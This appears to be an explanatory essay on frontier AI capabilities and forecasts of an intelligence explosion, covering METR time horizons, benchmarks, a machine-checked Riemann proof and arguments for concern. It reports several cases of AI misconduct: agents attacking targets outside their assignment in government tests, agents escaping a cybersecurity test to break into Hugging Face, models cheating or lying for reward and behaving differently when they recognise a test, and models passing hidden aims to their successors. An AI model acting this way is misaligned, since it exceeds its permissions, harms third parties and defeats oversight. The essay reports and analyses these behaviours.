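# The state of frontier AI capabilities and the case for concern about the next few years

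## What the strongest AI systems can do, and how it is measured

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In late 2026 the best known come from the American companies OpenAI (the GPT series), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini). The same model can answer a question in a chat window, repair software, or work for hours on a task described in a paragraph. The companies also use their models to help build the next ones, which is the source of most of the present concern. Some researchers and company heads think that AI systems could soon improve their successors faster than people can check the results, and that within a few years people might no longer be able to correct such systems or shut them down. Others expect slower change, or think the proposed remedies would be more burdensome than the danger justifies.

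Both camps argue from measurements of what the models can do. Many of these come from the companies that build the models, and much of the rest comes from two small research organisations. METR tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, and Epoch AI tracks trends across the industry.

### How developers build a frontier model

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a neural network (a mathematical function with a vast number of adjustable parameters) receives a passage of text and predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. An algorithm then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct token more probable. Developers repeat this process over trillions of tokens of web pages, books and computer code. The network learns grammar, chemistry and Python because they help it predict the next token, not because anyone programs them in.

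A second stage of training, reinforcement learning, teaches a text-predicting model to solve problems. The model attempts the same problem many times, a grader scores the attempts, and the training algorithm makes whatever led to high scores more likely in future. A computer needs very little computation to check a sum or run a program's tests, so developers can train models this way on an enormous scale in mathematics and coding. The choice of a research direction can't be checked this way, or can be checked only years later. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that *MIT Technology Review* credits reinforcement learning with the recent gains in coding and mathematics. In 2024 developers began to release reasoning models, which write out long intermediate working before they answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities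 Accelerated?* (2026) links a jump in measured ability to the arrival of these models, but notes that developers also introduced heavier reinforcement learning and more computation per answer over the same few months.

A trained model only maps an input to an output. To turn it into an agent, a developer wraps it in a program, called a scaffold or harness, that lets it run commands, edit files or open a browser, and feeds the results back to it. The model picks an action, receives the outcome and picks the next, sometimes for hundreds of steps. The harness matters a good deal, so a score measures the model and harness together. Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*, the launch page for a November 2026 model, gives Neon's score on SWE-sweep, a software engineering test, as 12.8% with a minimal harness and 39.0% with Google's own.

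Progress in these capabilities comes from growth in training compute and algorithmic efficiency. Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model, and it grows when a company buys more or faster chips or runs them for longer. Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of training compute, and it grows when someone finds a better network design, better data or a better training recipe. The product of the two is called effective compute. If a company trains with 3.5 times as much compute as a year earlier and its methods are three times as efficient, its effective compute has grown 10.5-fold. These numbers are close to the real ones. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, estimates that training compute has historically grown three- to fourfold a year and effective compute about tenfold.

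Improving efficiency takes both researchers, who propose changes, and experiments, which test them. Most experiments are small training runs that also need chips, so a company has to divide its chips among experiments, the next big training run and serving customers. Much of the later argument depends on whether AI can take over the researchers' work, and how much that would help while chips stay scarce.

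### The time horizon

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule, and a percentage score is hard to relate to anything outside the benchmark. In March 2025 METR proposed measuring models in human working time instead (Bloom, Broadley and colleagues, 2025). It defined a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. The resulting chart has circulated widely. Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, which criticises the measure, notes that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

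*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's running tracker, describes how METR measures AI agents. METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times them on self-contained tasks that a computer can score. Each task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful human attempts. An AI agent then tries each task six times. METR's staff check the runs for cheating, since agents sometimes get the score without doing the work. Finally, METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task.

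The curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of task length. Written out, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where *h* is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. At *t* = *h* the fraction in the bracket is 1 and the chance is one half. For the 80% horizon one solves *p* = 0.8, which gives *t* = *h* / 4^(1/β).

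Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, a time horizon of 14 hours at 50% success and one hour at 80%. The ratio between them is 14, so 4^(1/β) = 14 and β is about 0.53, which is a shallow slope. The curve then predicts success on about 66% of four-hour tasks and, if it holds that far out, about 26% of hundred-hour tasks. The model still fails one hour-long task in five despite a 50% horizon of nearly two working days, so the 80% figure is more useful to someone who needs reliability.

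A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The even chance of success at that length is an average across tasks, and the agent's chance on any particular task may be very different. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on the original set of tasks. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are those of a competent newcomer to the project, such as a freelance contractor. Someone who knows the code would often finish much sooner.

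METR moved to a larger set of 228 tasks in January 2026. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) announced the change and is the source of the first five rows below. The figure for Opus 4.6 is the rounded one in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. METR added Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, to its chart in May 2026.

| Model | Date | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | released March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
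| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | released February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | released April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | released August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | released November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | released February 2026 | about 12 hours | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview | tested March 2026 | at least 16 hours | – |

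On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake. The correction lowered the values of recent models by up to 20%, so the last two rows are not exactly comparable with those above them, but the growth is far larger than the correction. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a forecaster recalls guessing early in 2026 that the best model at the end of the year would reach a median of 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of less than about 15 hours. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 was halfway to the median guess.

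The estimated doubling time of the horizon depends on the start date of the trend line. METR gave 196 days for the whole period since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024, which correspond to growth of 3.6, 7 and 17 times a year. Later estimates are close to four months, or growth of eight times a year. The UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, put the doubling time of METR's 80% horizon at 4.2 months in May 2026. The choice of start date matters more than any single measurement. From 16 hours in March 2026, the horizon would grow by the end of 2027 to about 150 hours (a month of work) at the slowest of METR's rates and about 2,300 hours (more than a year of work) at the fastest.

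The measured rate also depends on the set of tasks. On the older set of 170 tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. On the new set it was 131 days, because the estimates for versions of GPT-4 fell by a third to a half and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by half. METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty, and says it had no rigid rule for choosing them.

METR calls its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, METR timed people on just five of those and estimated the rest, and the longest takes about 30 hours, according to Todd. When an agent completes nearly every task, there are too few failures to pin down the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and a few lucky runs can shift that estimate by many hours. Todd expected Mythos Preview's 50% horizon to be around 40 hours, beyond the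 reliable range. He expected its 80% horizon, which was still within range, to be six hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reads it as four hours on METR's chart. METR also measured OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and warned that the figures were not robust.

Longer tasks would help, but people have to complete them first. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that two human attempts at each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist labour and easily cost more than a million dollars, excluding the cost of designing the tasks. METR published a first response to this problem on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, along with open-ended tasks that no computer can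 score. Its full title adds that the capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an outside reanalysis of METR's data, accounted for uncertainty in the human times and for people's failed attempts at the tasks, both of which METR leaves out. The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variant, but the horizons changed much more. Counting the failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applied METR's method to another set of machine-learning tasks and also found a doubling time close to METR's, 4.8 months, but its horizon for Opus 4.6 was about 38 hours, three times METR's figure.

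The trend is more trustworthy than any single value on it, but it also needs some care. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) dropped the assumption that tasks get steadily harder for AI as the time humans need for them grows. He found that between two and thirty minutes, the time humans need makes almost no difference to how hard a task is for a model. A rise in time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than a rise from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold. Some of the rise from GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell within that easier range, but none of the rise since then did.

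### The Epoch Capabilities Index

METR's tasks are nearly all software work. Epoch's broader index, the ECI, combines 37 benchmarks, by Todd's count, into one score per model. Combining them is difficult because no model has been tested on all of them. GPT-4 was never tested on most of the 2026 benchmarks, and a new model would get full marks on most of those from 2023.

Epoch handles this with item response theory, which examiners use to compare candidates who sat different papers. Each model has an ability θ, and each question has a difficulty *b* and a sharpness *a*, which measures how cleanly the question separates strong models from weak ones. In the form that Epoch AI published for a companion mathematics index, the chance that a model answers a question correctly is σ(*a*(θ − *b*)), where σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. The chance is one half when the model's ability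 equals the question's difficulty. Epoch uses a computer to find the abilities and difficulties that best reproduce all the known results at once, and overlap between the tests that different models took puts all the models on a single scale. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

On that scale Epoch's published figures run from 125.8 for GPT-4 (March 2023) through 142.3 for OpenAI's o1 (December 2024) and 150 for GPT-5 (August 2025) to 167 for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026. In its September 2026 data Epoch puts the pace at about 14 points a year over the preceding two years. A point means little by itself, but Naam gives a rule of thumb: among the models that METR has tested, about five points go with one doubling of the 80% time horizon. The 17 points between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra would then amount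 to between three and four doublings in thirteen months, or one about every four months. This agrees with the recent METR trend, though it is not independent proof of it, since both measures lean on coding. (Anthropic keeps a version of its own, the AECI, with other benchmarks and another calibration, so the two sets of scores do not compare directly.)

An index of this kind hides a lot of detail because it averages results from different areas. When a model's score rises, the index doesn't show whether the model improved broadly or only in mathematics.

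### Hard tests, and how long they last

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small game-like environments without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% on 24 July. On 3 September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for all developers' models, and 99.9% with a second harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the foundation treats the lower figure as the one to compare with other models.

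AI systems also saturated FrontierMath Tier 4, in fourteen months. The tier consists of research-level mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check, and the best score at its launch in July 2025 was about 5%. In June 2026 Epoch, which runs the test, issued a corrected version with 43 problems in this tier, after finding errors in 42% of the problems across all of FrontierMath. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected tier in September 2026 and then solved the one problem that no AI had solved before. Epoch declared the tier saturated. The two scores come from different versions of the test, but the corrections could not plausibly account for such a large gap.

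Once models reach the top of a test, it can no longer rank them, and developers turn to newer tests. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol, in November 2026. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI claims a gain of 5.2 points over GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work, at less than a third of the cost. Sol comes within half a point of Astra on a coding test, FrontierCode 2.0, at about a fifth of the cost. Google puts Gemini 4 Neon third on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another composite score, with 61. The launch pages also show room for improvement. Neon scores 46.2% on FrontierCode 2.0 and takes first place on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, with only 56.3%. The companies chose which results to publish about their own products. Their cost claims are perhaps more interesting than the scores, because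 much of the improvement between September and November came from doing the same work for less money.

### Mathematics

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with Claude over about six weeks. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that every zero of the zeta function has real part 1/2, apart from those at the negative even integers. The function's zeros govern how the prime numbers are spread along the number line. Many other mathematical results depend on the hypothesis being true.

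Many people have wrongly claimed to have proved the Riemann Hypothesis. This proof came as a library of about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each step of an argument. A day later, the two organisations that look after Lean and its main library of mathematics, Mathlib, certified it. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that their statement declares "full confidence" in the proof.

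A check of this kind has to establish that every step follows from the last, and that the final theorem is really the Riemann hypothesis and not an easier statement with the same name. To check the steps, the checkers ran the proof through Lean's official kernel and several independent programs, two of which, con-leche and con-ron, have formal proofs of their own that they cannot accept a false argument. They used an inert export of the proof so that hidden code in the source files could not interfere. As for the theorem itself, IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two independent tools matched it against Mathlib's own statement of the hypothesis. Any remaining mistake would have to have gone undetected by all of these programs.

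The certificate covers the classical hypothesis. Alpöge also claims to have proved the generalized version, which concerns a wider family of functions called Dirichlet L-functions, but the joint statement does not cover it. By December, the Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to award its million-dollar prize for the problem. Its rules require publication in a recognised outlet, general acceptance among mathematicians and a wait of at least two years, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem* reports that James Maynard, an Oxford number theorist and Fields medallist, told *The New York Times* before the certificate came that he was "98 or 99 percent certain" of the proof. He has also pointed out that no human yet fully understands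 it. That may change, as Anthropic has used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, according to the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz.

By Alpöge's own account, as reported by IBTimes Australia, he directed the work toward a promising approach, and Claude then carried the technical side into mathematics he had only partly mastered. He used an internal version of the model that is not available to the public. The result is better evidence of what the strongest systems can do than any benchmark score, because no one could have trained a model on the answer and others can check it without relying on Anthropic.

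Other claims from the same autumn have weaker evidence behind them. In September OpenAI announced that an unreleased system had helped to solve part of another Clay Institute prize problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Business Today's *Anthropic's Claude AI takes on 167 year old maths mystery*, citing *The Guardian*, puts the scale of that effort at $15 million and 10,000 AI systems. In October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by the same model on open problems. Many came with Lean proofs, and these can be treated much like the Riemann proof, provided that someone has checked the statements as well as the steps. OpenAI warned that the manuscripts without Lean proofs could contain errors, so they are best treated as preprints.

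### Cyberattack and biology

An attempt to find a software flaw either works or does not, as in mathematics, so it is unsurprising that models have become good at it. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that OpenAI places both of its GPT-6.2 models at "critical" for cybersecurity, the top level of its own risk scale. GPT-6.2 Astra is also the company's first public model with a "high" rating for AI self-improvement, the capacity to speed up the development of new AI.

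The UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, with OpenAI's filters against cyber misuse switched off. The Next Web described the results in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026). In a supply-chain attack, the intruder tampers with software that the victim will later install. GPT-6 Astra completed a simulated attack of this kind in 29.2% of runs, without being asked and against targets outside its assignment, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The public version refuses advanced requests of this sort, so the results reflect what the underlying model can do in a simulation rather than what a customer can obtain. They also depend on both skill and inclination, since a model that could mount the attack but kept to its task would have counted as a zero. Agents also broke into the systems of real organisations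 in 2026.

OpenAI rates both GPT-6.2 models "high" for biology and chemistry, but the best experiment, a randomized trial in which novices attempted laboratory work with or without help from AI models, found no significant difference between the groups on the primary outcome. Luca Righetti, who helped run such a trial, discussed its lessons in METR's *Notes* in February 2026. A trial of this kind should count for more than a model's score on a written virology exam, because it directly tests the concern that AI helps people get further in the lab. But the models in the trial dated from mid-2025. Frontier scores on Epoch's index have since risen by about as much as they did between late 2023 or 2024 and mid-2025, and no comparable trial of 2026 models had appeared by October. The null result is therefore only weak evidence about the systems in use now, though it is good evidence about those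 of 2025.

### What the systems still do badly

AI agents succeed less often on real work than on test tasks of similar length. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) reports success rates for tasks that the company's own researchers give to agents. In October, agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. By METR's measure, models released the previous winter could already complete more than half of tasks that long. Success rates at OpenAI also varied widely by kind of work, at 79% for monitoring a training run, 35% for launching one, and 25% for writing the code that serves a finished model to users.

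The results are even worse when agents must succeed reliably. Naam calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks about nine minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure upward for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. METR's chart puts the same measure at four hours for Mythos Preview. Part of the gap arises because METR bases task length on how long newcomers take, and an insider may finish in a fraction of that time. Naam writes that METR estimates this effect at up to tenfold, but he finds a gap of more than thirtyfold when he extends METR's trend to the newest models. Real requests are also vaguer than test questions, and a vague request can defeat a human colleague as well. Agents have still improved at real work, since OpenAI's figures for the same two lengths of task were lower in March, at 23% and 13%.

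Automatic scoring also overstates what AI systems can do. METR showed code written by recent agents to the software's maintainers, and reported in March 2026 that the maintainers would have rejected about half of the fixes that passed the automatic tests of SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding benchmark. A fix can pass the tests and still be clumsy or break the project's conventions.

Prose is another weak spot, though opinions differ. Mowshowitz's newsletter of 26 November 2026 calls AI systems "remarkably bad" at writing. The journalist Kelsey Piper, whom he quotes there, has found it very hard to get the leading models to write detective fiction. They do better when she asks them to predict how an existing book continues. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, thinks that Gemini 4 Neon writes very well. Nobody can settle this with an automatic grader, which may be partly why the models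 have not improved at writing as they have in mathematics.

Poor judgment is the weakness that matters most for AI research. For its November 2026 update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI capability and had its own researchers mark the designs. The marks have risen within a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" for newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5, Newsroom America reports, but the researchers found none of the designs useful. Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. Matt Putz, one of the researchers behind the update, expects trends in this kind of work to remain hard to establish.

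## The case for alarm about the next few years

Poor research judgment still limits how much AI systems can contribute to building their successors. The people most alarmed about the next few years accept this, but they expect the weakness to shrink quickly because AI systems already do so much of the other research work. They also doubt that anyone will know how to control the resulting systems.

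Paul Christiano gave one of the fullest recent statements of this view in three public lectures in Toronto in November 2026. He helped to invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method behind ChatGPT, and later led safety work at the US government's main AI agency. Since September he has sat on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he gave the lectures in a personal capacity. His case, published with an introduction by Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, has roughly this form:

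1. AI already speeds up AI research.
2. The speed-up will compound, because better AI systems do more of the research and so produce still better systems sooner.
3. Systems much more capable than people may follow within a few years.
4. The methods for aligning and overseeing such systems are not ready.
5. People could therefore lose control of AI, unless companies and governments soon choose otherwise.

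Critics attack different steps. Premise 1 is the subject of the disputes over programmers' output and over whether AI progress has really sped up. People who expect slower change mostly deny premise 2 or reject the dates in premise 3. The debate over whether people would keep control concerns premise 4. People who want to continue AI development dispute the fifth step, and some of them would grant much of the rest. The argument fails without premise 4. It could still hold without any compounding, though, because ordinary progress might also produce systems far more capable than people, only later.

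Christiano bases premise 3 partly on mathematics, where AI systems produced a surge of results in October 2026. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he asked what would happen if machine learning had a similar surge. He granted that machine learning is messier and depends more on scarce chips, but said it also attracts far more investment. If progress since 2018 is a guide, he said, within four years there could be billions of AI systems that outperform the best humans at everything and think much faster.

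For premise 4 he points to training, which rewards high scores. Models increasingly cheat or lie to get them, and when developers penalise the cheating, a model sometimes learns to cheat in ways that are harder to notice. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports Christiano's point that models can also recognise a test and adjust their behaviour to suit the evaluator, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than it looks.

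Christiano's main example is an incident of July 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He thinks the agents followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would. But he also says they did not treat people as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely. Those are large differences from a takeover, so while the incident is strong evidence that agents will break rules and get past barriers in pursuit of a score, it is much weaker evidence that they would seek lasting power.

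### From I. J. Good to AI 2027

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Premise 4 is that this condition may not be met.

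Good did not work out how fast the explosion would go, but there have been several recent attempts to do so mathematically, including Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). The idea has also moved from science fiction into official documents. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* notes that a White House national security memorandum and the EU's AI Act both highlight concerns about AI that develops better AI. For *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Many in the field believe that AI will change the world more than any earlier technological revolution, and the paper traces this belief to the same feedback loop.

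The best-known modern version is *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, previously worked at OpenAI, and in 2021 he published a fairly accurate forecast of the following five years. *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on Astral Codex Ten by one of the co-authors, summarises the plot. AI agents improve gradually through 2025 and 2026. In 2027 coding agents become good enough to speed up AI research substantially, and an intelligence explosion takes AI past human level by the middle of the year and to superintelligence by early 2028. The US government draws the AI companies into a relationship like the one it has with defence contractors. China steals the leading American model and stays close behind, and the two countries race.

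The story has two endings. In one, the race continues, and an AI system that has shaped its successors to suit itself wipes out humanity around 2030. In the other, the leading American company slows down in time, and a small group of people keeps control.

The authors did not present this as what would probably happen. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, a co-author, says that they aimed for the most plausible story they could write at that level of detail, and that its timing was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began. By publication, their medians were later. The story puts the first big milestone, a superhuman coder, in 2027, while one set of estimates in AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) gives medians of 2028, 2030 and 2033. All the authors' models still had 2027 as one of the most likely single years. This is consistent with the later medians, because a forecast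 with a long tail of late dates peaks well before its median.

In February 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and found that events had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. The newsletter Second Thoughts objects that this figure mostly reflects benchmark scores and data-centre construction. Kokotajlo and Lifland's own estimates put uplift (how much AI help multiplies people's work) at only 17% of the predicted level, and the revenue of the leading AI companies at 80%. A reply from the authors' side says that revenue has since overtaken the prediction. Uplift matters most because the rest of the scenario depends on it, and in early 2026 it was the measure on which the scenario was furthest off.

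### How the forecasts moved

The group's main milestone is now the automated coder, which it defines as an AI system so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. The group first moved its forecasts later. At the end of 2025, its new model forecast superintelligence in 2034, according to The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'*, and Kokotajlo said events were going "somewhat slower" than in the scenario. His median forecast for the automated coder was late 2029.

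Forecasts moved earlier again during 2026. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median to the middle of 2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. In August the project reported that its timelines had shortened slightly again. The largest change came on 10 November, in Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). It concerns a later milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, which is reached when a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the best human researchers in the world and no AI. All the authors now expect this in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down, whereas Lifland's median had been around 2030. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

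Most of the change came from one source, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as before. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI accounts for a 1.7-fold speed-up, a level that the 2025 scenario reaches five months later. They then extrapolate in several ways:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
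|---|---|
| AI Futures model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Straight-line trend in research taste (judgment about what to try) | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in how much of Anthropic's research AI does | late 2027 |
| Trend in the uplift that staff report | mid-2028 |

The methods share much of their evidence, so their agreement is less impressive than it looks. Anthropic also redacted most of what METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate behind the February date. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up this large by November. Either METR's estimate is too high or the model was wrong. The forecasters looked for the error and reached no firm conclusion. Using only the model runs that match METR's estimate doesn't fix whatever caused the mismatch. The forecast is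 best read as a serious warning about 2027 from people who follow the evidence closely, with much wider uncertainty than a single date suggests. The forecasters say they published in a hurry and may have made mistakes in the modelling.

### The September 2026 paper

The broadest statement of concern came from Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* Its 22 authors include neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. They define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less. They focus on software because a company can use a better model for research almost immediately, while better chips need factories that take years to build.

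Chan and colleagues claim that AI systems are on track to automate most AI research and development within a few years, and possibly all of it. They cite Anthropic's report that in August 2026 its AI did 26% of the company's research and development work with only broad human supervision, up from 1% in March. On research judgment, they cite evidence that models can sometimes predict better than experts which ideas will work. They also estimate the potential size of an automated workforce. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and an AI agent uses roughly 500,000 on a task that would take a researcher a day, so AI agents could do 20 million researcher-days of work every day, give or take a factor of ten. This estimate assumes that expert-level systems would cost no more to run than today's, and running more copies of a mediocre researcher would not produce the work of a great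 one.

The mid-2028 date in press reports comes from a footnote in the paper, which extends METR's recent time-horizon trend and finds that by then AI systems would complete tasks that take people several months. The result does not depend on the fastest version of the trend. Starting from 16 hours in March 2026, a doubling every four months would give about 1,700 hours by the middle of 2028, or around ten months of work. But the calculation extends the trend far past the longest tasks METR has measured, and it refers to succeeding half the time on tasks with clear goals. The paper calls such extrapolations tentative.

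Whether automation would then cause an explosion depends on a race between two effects. More and better AI researchers make discoveries faster, while the easy discoveries run out. The authors write *A* for the quality of AI software and *E* for the amount of research labour, and model progress as

*dA*/*dt* = *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ.

Here λ measures how much extra labour helps, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Once AI does all the research, *E* grows in proportion to *A*, so the growth rate of *A* is proportional to *A*^(λ−β). Progress accelerates if the ratio *r* = λ/β is greater than 1 and gradually slows if it is less than 1.

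Historical data from three areas of AI research give central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9. With the average values, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, the second takes 3.4 and the third 2.6. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, the pace is more than ten times as fast as at the start, and a year's worth of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks.

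The same equation predicts infinite software quality after about 19 months, which is impossible. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that such models break down in the limit and that *r* must eventually fall below 1. The estimates of *r* are also imprecise. In two of the three research areas, the 90% interval extends below 1, so the data do not rule out fading progress. The estimates also come from years when computing power grew rapidly, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from the added computing power.

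Chan and colleagues also point to obstacles that the equation leaves out. Some tasks may resist automation, and a large training run can take three months or more however clever the researchers are. If experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that software alone could not produce an explosion. Nobody knows yet whether experiments have to grow this way. Chan and colleagues conclude that productivity gains have not reached the level needed to start an explosion but are probably approaching it, and they ask governments to prepare while the question is open. This is a much weaker claim than the AI Futures Project's, and the evidence supports it better.

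### Why speed is itself a danger

A company can test a new model for dangerous behaviour, correct it and test it again before using it widely, but this takes time. When the model also helps build its successor, the company has a strong reason to put it to work at once, which brings the successor sooner. Rodriguez stresses in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that each round leaves less time to verify one model before it starts work on the next.

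METR's assessment of Anthropic took 11 weeks. In Chan and colleagues' example, the fourth doubling of software quality takes about two months, so an assessment that long would be out of date before it was finished. The ninth doubling takes about two weeks. AI systems could also speed up testing, but people would then need a way to tell whether the AI testers were reliable, which Chan and colleagues describe as an unsolved problem.

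A model with undetected, unwanted aims could also pass them on to its successor, deliberately or not, by writing its training data or grading its work. As people do less of the research, they have fewer opportunities to notice such faults and gradually lose the skill to correct them. Olson (2026) notes in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their models did things that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Most of these incidents are not known to have harmed anyone, but with so many to examine, the two companies have little spare capacity for a faster research cycle.

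Institutions outside the companies move more slowly still, and laws and treaties can take years. An AI system might design a virus and a vaccine equally quickly, but the virus copies itself, while people have to manufacture the vaccine and give it to each recipient.

Speed is also why Christiano wants to slow down now rather than wait for clearer danger. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he argues that the AI companies' security is too weak for them to slow down safely in the middle of an intelligence explosion. A company that built a very powerful system and held it back could lose it to Chinese spies, and would then feel it had to keep racing even if its own models were going wrong.

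### Loss of control, misuse and concentrated power

Fast progress could lead to disaster in three different ways, and public warnings often fail to distinguish them. One is loss of control, in which AI systems act against the wishes of the people who run them, and those people can no longer correct them or shut them down. The term is ambiguous. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, quotes an OpenAI employee's complaint that some people use it as a euphemism for human extinction, while others mean a gradual loss of influence over events.

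Misuse occurs when an AI system helps a user who wants to do harm. It might help a terrorist group make a biological weapon, or a criminal attack a hospital's computers. Aligning the system more closely with its user's wishes does not prevent this. Companies have to refuse such requests and protect the model from theft, and governments have to strengthen defences such as vaccine production.

Power could also concentrate in whoever leads in AI. Chan and colleagues argue that an intelligence explosion might turn a state's modest military lead into a decisive one, and that rivals who foresaw this might strike first. Anyone who wants to seize power within a country today needs soldiers and officials to cooperate, and the attempt fails if enough of them refuse. A government that had automated those jobs would need far fewer people to cooperate. A company or faction with secret access to the best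 system might gain the same advantage.

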